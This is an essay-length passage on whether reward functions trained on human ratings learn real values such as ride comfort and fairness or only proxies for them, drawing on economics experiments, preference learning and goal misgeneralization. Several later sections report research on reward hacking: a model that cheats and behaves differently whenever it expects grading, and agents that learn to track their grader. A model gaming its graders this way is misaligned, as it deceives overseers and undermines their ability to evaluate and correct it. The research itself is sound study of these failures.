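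A reward function trained on such judgements would fail if its log contained only the final amounts, like the comfort network that received the car's accelerations but no information about the pedestrian. This failure is easier to repair, because the engineer can add the rejected alternatives to the log. The missing part of the standard is also easy to state: an 8/2 offer is worse if the proposer could have offered half. The experiment is strong evidence that equal shares are only a proxy for fairness, but it doesn't show that people's standard is tacit.

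A rejection also differs from a rating because it can be a way to punish the proposer. In a related experiment, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher changed the rules so that a refusal took two units from each player instead of everything. Refusing an 8/2 split then left the players with 6 and 0, which kept the gap between them the same. About 19% of responders still refused, compared with 56% under the ordinary rules. Those 19% can't have been trying to reduce inequality, so they were presumably giving up two units to punish the proposer.

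Strategy can also affect whether people reject an offer. When Güney and Newell let people play repeatedly with partners they could recognise, an average of 49% rejected an 8/2 split even though the proposer had no other offer available, compared with 14% in the one-off game. The researchers attribute such differences to the chance to build a reputation and gain from it later. A learner that treated each refusal as a low fairness score would have learned a bargaining tactic along with people's judgements of fairness.

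### When equal shares are the right answer

Christina Starmans, Mark Sheskin and Paul Bloom argued in *Why people prefer unequal societies* (2017) that people tend to prefer a fair but unequal division to an unfair equal one. Many experiments find that people like equal divisions, but in a typical experiment nobody has done anything to deserve more than anyone else, so the equal division is also the fair one. Starmans and her colleagues therefore argued that these results don't show a dislike of inequality itself.

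Alex Shaw and Kristina Olson asked six- to eight-year-olds to divide five erasers between two boys as a reward for cleaning up a room. Most of the children chose to throw the fifth eraser away rather than give one boy more. But when they heard that one boy had worked harder, they usually gave him the fifth eraser.

Social psychologists distinguish three principles for dividing a total $T$ among $n$ people. Equality gives everyone the same. Equity gives shares in proportion to what each person contributed, and need gives shares in proportion to what each requires. If $c_i$ is a person's contribution and $d_i$ her need, the shares are

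$$\frac{T}{n}\qquad\qquad T\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}\qquad\qquad T\,\frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}$$

If everyone has contributed the same amount and has the same needs, all three expressions equal $T/n$.

Suppose two workers who worked the same hours and support similar households share a £100 bonus. All three principles give each of them £50, so raters who hold different principles will give the same high score to an equal split and the same low score to a lopsided one. Many functions fit the same ratings, so ratings of cases like this can't determine which principle a network trained only on them should learn.

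Now suppose one worker put in 30 hours and the other 10, but the second has twice the need. An equal split still gives each £50, a split by hours worked (equity) gives the first £75, and a split by need gives the second £67.

An equal split is a tempting proxy for fairness because it usually matches people's judgements when they have no reason to treat anyone differently, and because it is easy to check against payroll records of what each person received. To apply equity, the engineer must also measure contributions and decide whether covering for a sick colleague counts. To apply need, she must know people's needs, which may be private. If the data include neither contributions nor needs, equality is the only one of the three principles that a network can compute.

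Claure and colleagues consider human-robot teams whose members will often differ in skill. In their example, a factory robot divides its help between a fast, experienced worker and a slow beginner. They cite equity research in which people accepted unequal allocations that matched each person's contribution. A fairness test for such a robot would therefore need workers who contribute unequal amounts.

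### A rule trained on votes

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, tested people with unequal means in a four-player game. In every round, one player (the head) receives 10 coins, and the other three (the tails) each receive an equal number, between 2 and 10. Each player decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then divides it among the players.

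The researchers started with three rules based on political philosophies. The strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally. The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times what she put in. The liberal egalitarian rule divides the fund according to what fraction of her coins each player contributed, so that players answer for their choices but not for how much they started with.

Suppose the head contributes 5 of her 10 coins, and each tail contributes both of her coins. The fund of 11 coins grows to 17.6.

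| Rule | Head gets back | Each tail gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 |

If all four players start with the same number of coins, the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules give identical payouts. If they also contribute the same amount, the strict egalitarian rule gives the same payouts too. As in the office example, you can tell which rule is being used only when the players are unequal.

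To find a more popular rule, Koster and colleagues first trained neural networks to imitate how people had played in pilot games. They then used reinforcement learning to train another network to divide the fund so as to win the most votes from these simulated players. Finally, real people played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival rule, in varying order, and voted for the rule they wanted to play under again.

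| Rival to the learned rule | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% of 776 |
| Libertarian | 60.8% of 740 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% of 1,744 |
| Rule trained on simulated players who maximise their income | 57.2% of 736 |
| Trained human referees | 62.4% of 244 |

Like the liberal egalitarian rule, the learned rule paid people according to the fraction of their coins they had contributed, rather than in equal shares. This moved money from the player who started with the most coins to the others. But the learned rule paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their coins. Its lead over the liberal egalitarian rule depended on the starting positions. It won 64.5% of the votes when everyone started with the same number of coins, but 47.4% when the starting positions were most unequal, which is not reliably different from half.

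The human referees matter most for the question of tacit values. These 61 people had already played the game, practised dividing the fund for about an hour and earned £2 for every vote they won. Even so, they gave the tails too little credit for contributing a large share of their few coins. Players were better at recognising a rule they liked than people like them were at producing one. The engineers who struggled to choose weights for the simulated spacecraft had a similar problem. However, the referees had far less practice than the network. Koster and colleagues also kept the network simple enough to describe in words, so people can now state the previously unstated rule it found.

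### Votes from people with money at stake

Koster and colleagues asked players which rule they wanted to play again for real money, but did not ask them about fairness. A player who thought a rule unfair but profitable had a good reason to vote for it, so the votes are weaker evidence about fairness than direct answers would have been.

The researchers' own model of voting makes this plain. In pilot games, the best predictor of a player's vote was her own payout relative to the coins she started with. They therefore had simulated players vote on that alone. If $r_A$ is the sum of a player's payouts under rule A, each divided by her starting coins, and $r_B$ is the same sum under rule B, her chance of voting for A is

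$$p(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.4\,(r_A-r_B)}}$$

A tail who starts each round with 2 coins and gets 2 more in total under A has a difference of 1, so she votes for A with a probability of 80%. The head needs 10 extra coins to reach the same probability. When voters are otherwise evenly split, a coin paid to such a tail therefore moves the expected vote five times as much as a coin paid to the head. This alone would push the network to help the poorer players, even if no player had a view about fairness.

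People may also have voted against equal sharing for reasons unrelated to fairness. When four players divide the fund equally, each gets back only 0.4 coins for every coin she puts in, so she earns more by contributing nothing and sharing what the others put in. Contributions under this rule fell from round to round. Someone who thought equal shares were fair may still have voted against them because she wanted a larger fund.

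The network also could not win the majority's votes just by paying them more. The rule trained on income-maximising players did something close to this, paying mainly the tails when they started with less. The head soon stopped contributing, everyone had less to share, and real players preferred the other rule. The votes reflect players' own income, the size of the fund and perhaps fairness, but the experiment did not measure their effects separately.

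Saetra and colleagues (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, describe the approach as essentially experimental economics combined with machine learning. That seems right, and it need not be a criticism. Games with real money reveal people's behaviour better than questionnaires can, but that behaviour is partly self-interested. Another problem is that a system trained on majority votes could favour the majority at the minority's expense. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it less serious in their game because the majority there is also the poorer group.

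The engineer can get closer to a fairness judgement in simple ways. Claure and colleagues asked each Tetris player how fair the number of pieces was to her partner and, separately, to herself. If the two answers always moved in opposite directions, the engineer would suspect self-interest. She could also ask outsiders. In an experiment by Fehr and Fischbacher, an onlooker with 50 units of money watched one player decide how much of 100 units to share with another who had none. The onlooker could pay to reduce the first player's income but gained nothing by doing so. Players who shared nothing lost roughly 30% of their income this way. People evidently have views about divisions that don't affect them, and will pay to act on those views.

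Training a division rule on such judgements would be a more direct test than training it on votes. In *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) take up the broader aim of learning social and economic policies, for systems such as prices, taxes and elections. By contrast, Kumar and Yeoh's 2025 method collects no judgements of fairness, because the designer supplies the formula. They tested it on ride-sharing, job allocation and homelessness prevention. In homelessness prevention, need is presumably the main reason to help one household before another, but a formula over payoffs can take need into account only if the designers have already built it into the payoffs.

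### Raters who disagree

Even outsiders with nothing to gain may disagree about what is fair. *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (2007), by Alexander Cappelen, Astri Drange Hole and colleagues, describes an experiment in which participants first chose how much to invest, and chance gave each a high or low rate of return. They were then paired, and each proposed how to divide the pair's combined earnings.

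Suppose one player invests 100 and chance doubles it, while her partner invests 200 and chance quadruples it. They have 1,000 to divide. A strict egalitarian gives each 500. A libertarian lets each keep what their own investment produced, 200 and 800. A liberal egalitarian ignores the luck and divides the total in proportion to what they invested, 333 and 667.

Cappelen and colleagues treated each proposal as a compromise between the proposer's own income and her ideal of fairness, which let them estimate self-interest and ideals separately. All three ideals had adherents, but none had a majority. James Andreoni and Lise Vesterlund found a similar mixture in a simpler game, in which one person divides money with another and each coin given away may be worth more or less to the recipient than to the giver. Of 141 people, 44% were completely selfish, 35% tended to equalise the payoffs and 21%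 tried to make the total as large as possible.

A learner that pools such raters may end up with a standard that none of them holds. For example, a strict egalitarian and a libertarian might rate every way the pair could divide the 1,000. The egalitarian thinks the first player should get 500, and the libertarian thinks she should get 200. If both start from 10 points and subtract in proportion to the square of a division's distance from their ideal, their average score is highest when she gets 350, which neither thinks is fair. If they subtract in proportion to the distance itself, every division that gives her between 200 and 500 has the same average. The standard a network learns from the pooled scores would then depend on how people use a rating scale, which has nothing to do with justice.

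Disagreement like this shows that people don't all apply a single standard to every case, but they might still have tacit values if each rater applies her own standard consistently. The engineer can check by having people rate the same divisions twice, as with the passenger's repeated rides. If each person agrees with her own earlier scores much better than with other people's, there are several standards to learn, and pooling the ratings obscures them. If people disagree with themselves as much as with one another, there may be little to learn beyond the average.

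Some people who disagree about fairness may still share a standard. The liberal egalitarian and the libertarian could both believe that people should keep what they are responsible for, and differ only over whether a lucky investor is responsible for her return. Two raters who share that principle might disagree about whether a worker is responsible for missing a deadline when her train was late, then agree once they learn that she always takes the last possible train.

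Each of the three ideals fits in a short formula, so none of them is tacit. A tacit standard would have to lie in how people apply or combine them, such as when bad luck excuses a small contribution, or how much need outweighs an hour of extra work. The rejected offers cannot reveal such a standard because the responders had done no work and had no particular needs to weigh, and the votes cannot because the voters had their own payouts to think about.

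## What makes a learner pick the value over the proxy

Even if people apply a tacit standard and their ratings reflect it, a learner may pick up a proxy such as equal shares or low jerk instead. But this isn't inevitable. In the experiment with red and blue cubes, one network usually learned size even though colour fitted the labels equally well. An engineer can therefore partly control the outcome through what the learner can represent, which rides people rate, what else she asks them, and what the learner has already learned.

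### What the learner can represent

Kalabić, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2019), in *Learning autonomous vehicle passengers’ preferred driving styles using g-g plots*, adjusted a simulated car to the comfort of three passengers. Each passenger sat in a moving chair in front of a screen while the car drove laps of a track, and pressed a button for yes or no when asked questions such as "Did you like the braking?" The car had to keep its forward acceleration $a_x$ and sideways acceleration $a_y$ within

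$$\left|\frac{a_x}{a_{\max}}\right|^p+\left|\frac{a_y}{c_{\max}}\right|^p\le 1$$

where $a_{\max}$ and $c_{\max}$ are the passenger's limits for speeding up and turning. A separate braking limit replaces $a_{\max}$ when the car slows down. The exponent $p$ sets how much the car may do at once. If it is turning at 60% of its sideways limit, it may use 80% of its forward limit when $p$ is 2, but only 40% when $p$ is 1.

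A passenger's yes raised the limit in question, and a no lowered it. Only a no changed the exponent. The answers could change only these four numbers. If a passenger disliked a bend because the car ran close to the barrier, her no would lower the sideways limit, and the car would take the bend more slowly but just as close to the barrier.

Similarly, one passenger kept saying no when the car accelerated through a curve, which lowered the exponent. The passenger later explained that, judging by the speedometer, the car seemed to be accelerating too fast for a curve. The chair couldn't reproduce a sustained sideways force, so the objection was based largely on the speedometer. The learner could record the objection only as a limit on combined acceleration, because it had no other way to record anything about that curve.

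Kalabić and colleagues conclude that such limits represent a passenger's preferred style well. But their method would have produced four numbers whatever the passengers cared about. Its updating rule also makes the limits settle, because when a passenger reverses an earlier answer, the current value becomes a bound that the limit can't cross. One passenger rejected a level of sideways acceleration and then repeatedly accepted it, but the car could no longer exceed that level.

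A learner this narrow has two advantages. It needed only ten to twelve minutes with each passenger, and it can't pick up a strange proxy because the engineer has already chosen the proxy.

Katz, Maleki and colleagues, in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, gave their learner more freedom. They asked 15 licensed drivers to compare pairs of simulated drives in which another car changes lanes. The researchers described each drive by four hand-written features, which covered lane position, speed, heading and distance from the other car. They then added a fifth feature, the output of a small neural network:

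$$r(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{4}w_i\,\phi_i(x)+w_5\,\phi_{\text{net}}(x)$$

Here $x$ is the state of the two cars, each $\phi$ is a feature and each $w$ is its weight. Training adjusted the weights and the network together, using 70 comparisons from each person. Adding the learned feature to the four hand-written ones improved predictions of people's choices on 75 new pairs for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. It also made the highest-scoring drive vary from person to person, whereas with only the hand-written features that drive was almost the same for nearly everyone.

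In a sense, people's choices conveyed something the designers had failed to write down. The network's inputs were lane position, speed, heading and distance from the other car, which the hand-written features already used, so the improvement came from how these quantities count, not from a new quantity. For one driver, the hand-written heading feature fell gradually as the car turned away from straight ahead, while the learned feature dropped sharply. People who can easily list what matters on a drive may find it much harder to describe the shape of such a curve.

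The inputs also limited what the network could learn. It received the distance to the other car but not whether that car was in front or behind, so it had to score both cases the same. When Katz and colleagues added an input based on the cars' relative position and speed, the network learned that one driver preferred to be in front, but the extra input didn't have the same effect for everyone.

Giving the learner more freedom can also do harm. It failed to make choices easier to predict for only one driver, the one whose choices the hand-written features had predicted best. The highest-scoring drive for this driver was also the only one that failed the researchers' check for staying on the road and avoiding a collision. Tien and colleagues found a similar problem with their robot arm, which did better when its reward network received fewer irrelevant inputs. A more flexible learner can represent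 the value, but it can also represent more proxies, and the ratings have to distinguish them from the value.

### Choosing which rides to rate

In the example of the three rides, suppose the learner considers the jerk formula and the gap formula equally likely, and the passenger gives the wrong answer to one comparison in ten. If the engineer asks her to compare rides A and C, her answer won't help the learner choose between the formulas, because both score A higher. But the jerk formula scores ride D, the smooth tailgating, above C by 9 to 3, while the gap formula scores C above D by 3 to 1.5. If the passenger says she prefers C to D, the probability of the gap formula rises from 50% to 90%.

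The expected information gain measures how much a question is worth:

$$I=H(\theta)-\mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\big[H(\theta\mid\text{answer})\big]$$

where $\theta$ is the unknown reward function and $H$ is the learner's uncertainty about it, in bits. Comparing A with C gains 0 bits. Comparing C with D gains 0.53 bits, or about half of what the learner needs to be certain which formula is right. Engineers call this approach active learning, because the program picks the questions.

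The calculation works only if the gap formula is still one of the learner's candidate reward functions. If every candidate depends on jerk alone, the learner will have no reason to ask about a ride because of its gap.

An informative comparison can also be a poor question to ask a person. Katz and colleagues show a pair of drives that the information-gain method produced. In the first, the car repeatedly crashes into the other vehicle, and in the second, it leaves the road and starts driving backwards. A passenger can say which is worse, but her answer has little to do with what makes an ordinary ride comfortable. The researchers instead showed people drives that were each the best under some plausible set of weights.

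*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) tested whether better questions prevent a learner from settling on a proxy. In three of the paper's six tasks, an agent carries a glass of water across a grid to a goal. The water ripples when the agent moves and calms when the agent stops. In recordings where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, calm water predicts success. A learner that mistakes calm water for the goal will reward an agent for stopping anywhere.

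Their method, IMPEC, uses a network that keeps a range of possible weights to find the run whose rating would reduce the network's uncertainty most. The rater then places that run in an ordered list of earlier ones, where equally good runs share a place. One placement settles many comparisons, because a run that beats the tenth on the list must also beat the eleventh. A list of 30 runs with no ties contains 435 comparisons. In this respect the list resembles a rating scale more than a set of separate comparisons.

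Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the method and counted how many of 25 training runs ended with a poor agent.

| Method | Failed runs out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Standard comparisons | 6 |
| Informative comparisons, without a ranked list | 6 |
| Ranked list of randomly chosen runs | 4 |
| Informative runs and ranking, without the implied comparisons | 3 |
| Full method | 2 |

Choosing informative pairs did not help on its own. The full method did best, but its advantage over the standard method could be chance ($p=0.08$). It had the highest average score in five of the six tasks, but the improvement over the standard method was convincing in only one. More data also helped. In a task where the agent had to cross a strip of lava, the standard method needed 1,500 comparisons to become as consistent as the full method was with 300 questions.

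The preferences apparently came from a program, since the researchers set the amount of noise themselves. They kept it low, but noise could be a serious problem for the ranked list, because one wrong answer puts a run in the wrong place and creates many wrong comparisons.

Chen and colleagues also made the learner choose from a fixed set of recordings, at most a tenth of them poor runs, to imitate settings where failures have serious consequences. To learn that calm water isn't the goal, the learner needs a recording of a run that stops somewhere else. If no car in the engineer's fleet ever followed another closely and smoothly, no method of choosing questions will find ride D in her logs. She would have to stage it, probably in a simulator.

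### Asking which feature mattered

The engineer could also ask the passenger whether the jerk or the gap was the reason. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), people chose the better of two simulated drives and then said which of seven features, including speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane, was most responsible for their choice.

Suppose ride X has a little less jerk than ride Y and a slightly longer gap. If the passenger prefers X, the learner can infer only that the two differences together favour X. If she adds that the gap mattered most, the learner can infer that the difference in gap probably counts for more than the difference in jerk. It treats her reason as noisy evidence, so later comparisons can outweigh it.

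Ten students answered 20 questions with reasons and 20 without. In ten new situations, they then chose between the drives that the two resulting reward functions scored highest. They preferred the drive from the reward function learned with reasons 74% of the time.

In a pilot study, people also compared drives more consistently when they had to give reasons. According to the fitted model, for two drives whose rewards differ by 1, they would pick the better one 99.6% of the time, compared with 83% without reasons. This seems to contradict the jam study, in which giving reasons made judgements worse. But the method that asked for reasons also selected drives that differed in only a few features, which the researchers say may have made the comparisons easier.

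Asking for reasons partly brings back the need to put values into words, which ratings were supposed to avoid. The passenger only has to recognise a reason on a list, which is easier than writing a rule, and she doesn't have to say how much it counts. But someone else has to write the list, and she has to understand every item. If her discomfort comes from something nobody has named, the list won't include it.

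Her reason may also be wrong. The shoppers who chose the right-most stockings denied that position had mattered, so they probably wouldn't have picked position from a list of reasons. The 2018 study's researchers had found that people think they want a self-driving car to drive as they do, but actually prefer a more defensive one. Their learner allows for random mistakes in people's reasons, but if a passenger always blamed the brakes by mistake, it would give braking too much weight.

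Letting people answer "I don't know" when asked to explain a choice can limit the damage. In simulations with noisy answers, the learner assigned a probability of about 0.8 to weights close to the true ones with this option, and about 0.6 without it. The option suits tacit values well because a passenger who can't explain her choice doesn't have to invent a reason, and her choice still counts. The engineer could also include some pairs of rides with identical braking. If the passenger gives braking as her reason for preferring one of them, the engineer should give her other explanations less weight.

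### Concepts the learner already has

So far the learner has had to build its idea of comfort from the ratings. A pretrained model, which has learned to predict large amounts of text or images before anyone rates anything, may already have one. John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* gives a reason to expect this, based on what he calls natural abstractions. An abstraction keeps only the information about a thing that is relevant to things far away from it. Since no practical system can track every detail, Wentworth expects very different systems that predict well to end up using the same abstractions.

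Comfort could be a natural abstraction. A model could predict whether a passenger will complain, grip her seat or book the same car again by tracking every jolt and near miss, but a single variable for how comfortable she was would predict much of the same behaviour. Wentworth asks whether human values as a whole are a natural abstraction, and he recognises that many readers will immediately say no. Comfort seems an easier case, because people write about it often and it affects what they do next.

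If the model has such a concept, the ratings only need to single it out. Picking one concept out of a million takes about 20 bits of information, while specifying the weights for ten measurements, at 8 bits each, takes 80. A learner that favours simple explanations would choose comfort over the list of measurements, and might apply it correctly to an amber light nobody had rated. Networks don't literally do this calculation, but it shows why Wentworth's argument gives some reason to hope that ratings can convey a value.

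However, the argument works only against complicated proxies. Low jerk is also a single concept, and a model trained on physics textbooks has learned it. So the engineer still needs ratings of rides that are uncomfortable despite low jerk, or comfortable despite high jerk.

"What raters approve of" is also a ready-made concept, and it fits the data better because the labels record the raters' approval. Suppose the learner allows for a 10% chance of a random mistake in each comparison, and in five comparisons people watching on video preferred a swaying ride to a steady one. Each of these answers has a probability of 90% if the learner's concept is approval by video raters, and 10% if it is comfort. Together, the five answers shift the odds towards approval by a factor of $9^5$, or about 59,000. To offset this shift, comfort would have to start out almost 16 bits simpler than approval.

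Experiments on language models show that earlier training can change what a model learns from the same examples. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes a study led by Chloe Li in which two copies of a model learned the same preferences about cheese. One copy had first read documents that attributed these preferences to pro-American values, and the other had read documents that attributed them to affordability. After learning the preferences, the first copy took more pro-American positions on policy, while the second came to favour accessible products in art and fashion.

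The cheese preferences fitted both values equally well, so the prior concepts must have made the difference. But the effect depended on documents that explicitly presented the preferences as consequences of the value, and mentioning the two together wasn't enough. An engineer could use this method to teach a model that her passengers care about feeling safe, but she would first have to know that and write it down. The team hadn't tested whether the effect survives reinforcement learning.

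A model may also learn both the value and the grader's standard, and switch between them. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* discusses an experiment in which Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a version of their language model Claude on faulty tasks that encouraged cheating. This model cheated on graded tasks, but it did no worse than the ordinary version on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot, but the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible. A car with a similar split might drive considerately on ordinary trips and chase high scores whenever it expected a rating.

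### What varied training removes

Training on enough different situations might keep a model from learning a proxy. A trick that works in one situation would fail in others, and only a broader standard would keep earning high ratings. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports a result that supports this. OpenAI's researchers added a small number of realistic conversations to a model's reinforcement learning. The conversations were designed to test traits such as truthfulness, fairness and concern for people's well-being. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone improved results outside health, and training without any health or science conversations improved results on health.

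So the model learned more than what to say about medicine. It may have learned something general about honesty or fairness, or about what evaluators look for. Benchmarks can't easily show which, because a model that has learned to please evaluators should also do well on them.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) suggests a theoretical reason to take the second possibility seriously. Its mathematical framework describes the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. Seeking reward is one such strategy because, as Højmark and colleagues put it, an agent that tracks its grader can score well under almost any reward function.

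An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, shows how this could happen. In each environment, the agent either reasons about how it will be graded or relies on a task-specific skill. It gets better at whichever it uses, and some of the improvement carries over to other environments. Suppose half of each improvement in reading the grader carries over to every other environment, but only a tenth of each improvement in a task-specific skill does. With ten environments, the agent learns to read the grader $1+9\times0.5=5.5$ times as fast as it would with one, but learns each task-specific skill only $1+9\times0.1=1.9$ times as fast.

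Reward-seeking wins in the model only under further assumptions. Reasoning about the grader has to give the agent some advantage on average, and skill at it has to carry over between tasks at least as well as the specific skills do. The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including that getting better at a task directly does nothing for an agent that reasons about the grader. One reader pointed out that arithmetic carries over well between tasks without being a way of seeking reward. The same is true of driving comfortably. Leaving a sensible gap and slowing early for pedestrians are useful on almost any road, so a variety of roads should favour these habits over tricks that work on only one.

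Varied training may therefore rule out narrow proxies such as low jerk but still leave two possible aims, comfort and pleasing raters. Both lead to the same driving wherever the raters judge well. If the raters make a consistent mistake, pleasing them earns the higher score, no matter how many roads the training covers. Adding raters who are better placed to judge might help, but an agent that can tell which kind of rater it has could learn to please each kind.

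The outcome also depends on how the agent behaves before this training begins. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, to track traits that training doesn't reward directly. In its simplest form, the change in the average level of a trait $s$ is

$$\Delta\bar s=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,s)}{\bar w}$$

where $w$ is how strongly training reinforces each piece of behaviour and $\bar w$ is its average. Suppose a car slows early for pedestrians on 20% of its drives, and training reinforces those drives 1.2 times as strongly as the rest because they happen to be smoother. After one round, the share rises to about 23%, although the reward contains nothing about pedestrians. If the car never slows early, the covariance is zero and the share stays at zero. The equation closely matched the results of a constructed test, in which the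 researchers varied how common a trait was at the start and how strongly it was correlated with quality.

Both habits that belong to the value and habits that only please the rater can spread in this way. The related post *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also argues that the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it tries first. An engineer might therefore start with an agent that already drives considerately, for instance one that has imitated careful drivers, and then reward it for high ratings.

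Reinforcement learning may not produce reward-seeking in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the pseudonymous researcher vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 result of Højmark and colleagues on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This suggests that the effect depends on the model or its training, though one failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the original result.

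A small network that only steers a car is unlikely to seek reward deliberately, but it also doesn't start with a concept of comfort, so it has to rely on whatever the engineer measures. A large pretrained model could start with that concept, but it would have learned it from the same human writing from which it learned what raters are and what they tend to like.

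## How each view would be tested outside the training conditions

The engineer can't find out what her network has learned by testing it on more rides like the ones her passengers rated, because the value, the verdict and the proxy put those rides in nearly the same order. This is true whether she trains a small network or adapts a large pretrained one. She needs new cases that the three would put in different orders. She should also write down each view's predictions before she looks at any scores, because afterwards she could make almost any result fit the view she already held.

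### Five cases and what each view predicts

The predictions depend on who supplied the training ratings. Suppose the people who rated the rides watched them on video, and those who rated the splits saw only how much each person received. The proxy for comfort is low jerk, and the proxy for fairness is equal shares.

| New case | Score if the learner has the value | Score if it has the proxy | Score if it has the raters' verdict |
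|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth ride close behind a lorry | Low | High | Low, because the video shows the gap |
| Hard brake that plainly avoids a child | Fairly high | Low | Fairly high, because the video shows the child |
| Equal split after unequal work | Low | High | High, because the raters didn't know who did the work |
| Unequal split that all had agreed to | High | Low | Low, because the raters didn't know about the agreement |
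| Ride that looks calm on video but feels bad | Low | High, if the cause is a slow sway | High |

Testing the three views takes at least two cases, because scores are only high or low and at least two views must predict the same score in any single case. The lorry ride and the calm-looking ride are enough to distinguish all three. A reward function that has learned comfort scores both rides low. One that has learned low jerk scores both high, and one that has learned the video raters' verdict scores the lorry ride low and the calm-looking ride high.

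The last column depends on what the raters know. If the engineer tells them who did the work and what everyone agreed to, their verdicts on the two splits should match the value, and the splits then test only for the equal-shares proxy.

Some entries for the value are debatable. A strict egalitarian would score the equal split high no matter who did the work, because for her equality is the value itself, not a proxy for it. So the engineer has to work out the fairness predictions separately for each rater. The wording of the question also matters, because a passenger thrown against her seat belt may be glad that the car missed the child and still call the ride uncomfortable.

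The table assumes that the log records the lorry, the child, the hours worked and the agreement. Without these details, no reward function could score these cases correctly, so a failure would show only that the log was incomplete.

### Pairs that pull two standards apart

A single score from a reward function means little, because adding ten points to every ride's score wouldn't change which ride ranks highest. So the engineer turns each conflict case into a pair of rides to compare, and she can build these pairs in several ways.

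A tester can hold the proxy fixed and vary the value, for example by comparing two equally smooth rides, one of which follows a lorry too closely. A model that scores only jerk would rate both rides the same. The 8/2 offers with different alternatives follow this pattern, as do the robot paths that Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues scored under four different errands.

She can also hold the value fixed and vary the proxy by comparing two rides that passengers find equally comfortable, although one has twice the jerk. A function that has learned comfort should score them about the same. Passing this check is not enough, because a function that gives every ride a 5 would also pass. Jeung and colleagues make a similar point about their robot reward models, which could be steady when an instruction was reworded and still be consistently wrong.

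Finally, she can compare a smooth ride at a short gap with a jerkier ride at a long one. This shows only which quantity counts for more. A function that gives most of its weight to the gap but slightly too much to jerk would still rank the two rides correctly, and only the pairs with equal comfort would reveal the remaining error.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known conflict test comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). It used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and earns its only reward by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. The agent still dodged obstacles competently, so it had kept its skill but pursued the wrong goal.

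How badly it failed depends on the comparison. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the test on 50,000 new levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves and jumps right at random | 55.5% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.1% |
| Agent pursuing both possible goals at once | 65.4% |
| Agent told which goal was meant | 71.7% |

The trained agent scored 59%, compared with 55.5% for an agent that doesn't seek coins. Over 50,000 levels the difference is too large to be luck, but it could come from the trained agent having learned to avoid lava and monsters rather than to seek coins. Armstrong and colleagues settled the matter by watching it play. In one level it jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall, with the coin in view behind it.

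The two better agents used a proprietary method that compared the training levels with 50 new, unrewarded ones and produced two candidate rewards, one for the coin and one for the end of the level. A person then looked at a picture of each and chose the coin. This single choice raised the success rate by about six points compared with pursuing both rewards.

A poor score also doesn't prove that an agent is following a proxy, because the agent may just be incompetent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore checks that its agents do well in levels where both goals lead to the same behaviour, and measures how much proxy reward they collect where the goals differ. Likewise, if the engineer's reward function ranks the lorry rides wrongly, she should check that it still ranks ordinary rides well and that jerk predicts its mistakes.

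Langosco and colleagues also used a conflict test to tell apart two proxies, "move right" and "go to the end wall", which predict the same behaviour in every normal level. When they made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and in 950 test images the presence of a coin made no detectable difference to those estimates. The system had thus learned one proxy for choosing actions and another for estimating reward.

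Varying the coin's position during training fixed much of the problem. Placing it at random in just 2% of training levels helped greatly, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found coins everywhere.

The CoinRun agents, however, trained on the true reward, not on human ratings. Tien and colleagues point out that their failure is therefore different from learning the wrong reward function. A car could drive badly even if its reward function is right, so the engineer should test the reward function and the driving separately.

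### Happy faces and edited answers

The HappyFaces benchmark, which dates from 2022 or earlier, applies the same idea to pictures. In the labelled images, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written on it and every unsmiling face has "SAD". The unlabelled images mix up the expressions and words. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* calls for a program that produces two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word. A person can then say which was meant.

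When 10% of the unlabelled images were mixed, the best method classified 92.5% of test images correctly. It averaged 90.3% across mixing rates from 0% to 30%. The baseline is again high because half the test images are mixed, so a classifier that gets all the matching ones right and guesses on the rest scores 75%.

HappyFaces has no agent and no ratings, but it allows for two legitimate readings of its labels. Someone who wanted to train a text reader would be right to call the smiling face with "SAD" written on it sad. The labels fit either task, but one answer about one mixed image would show which task the designer had in mind. The engineer could likewise search her unrated rides for ones that were smooth or kept a safe gap, but not both, then ask a passenger about one of them.

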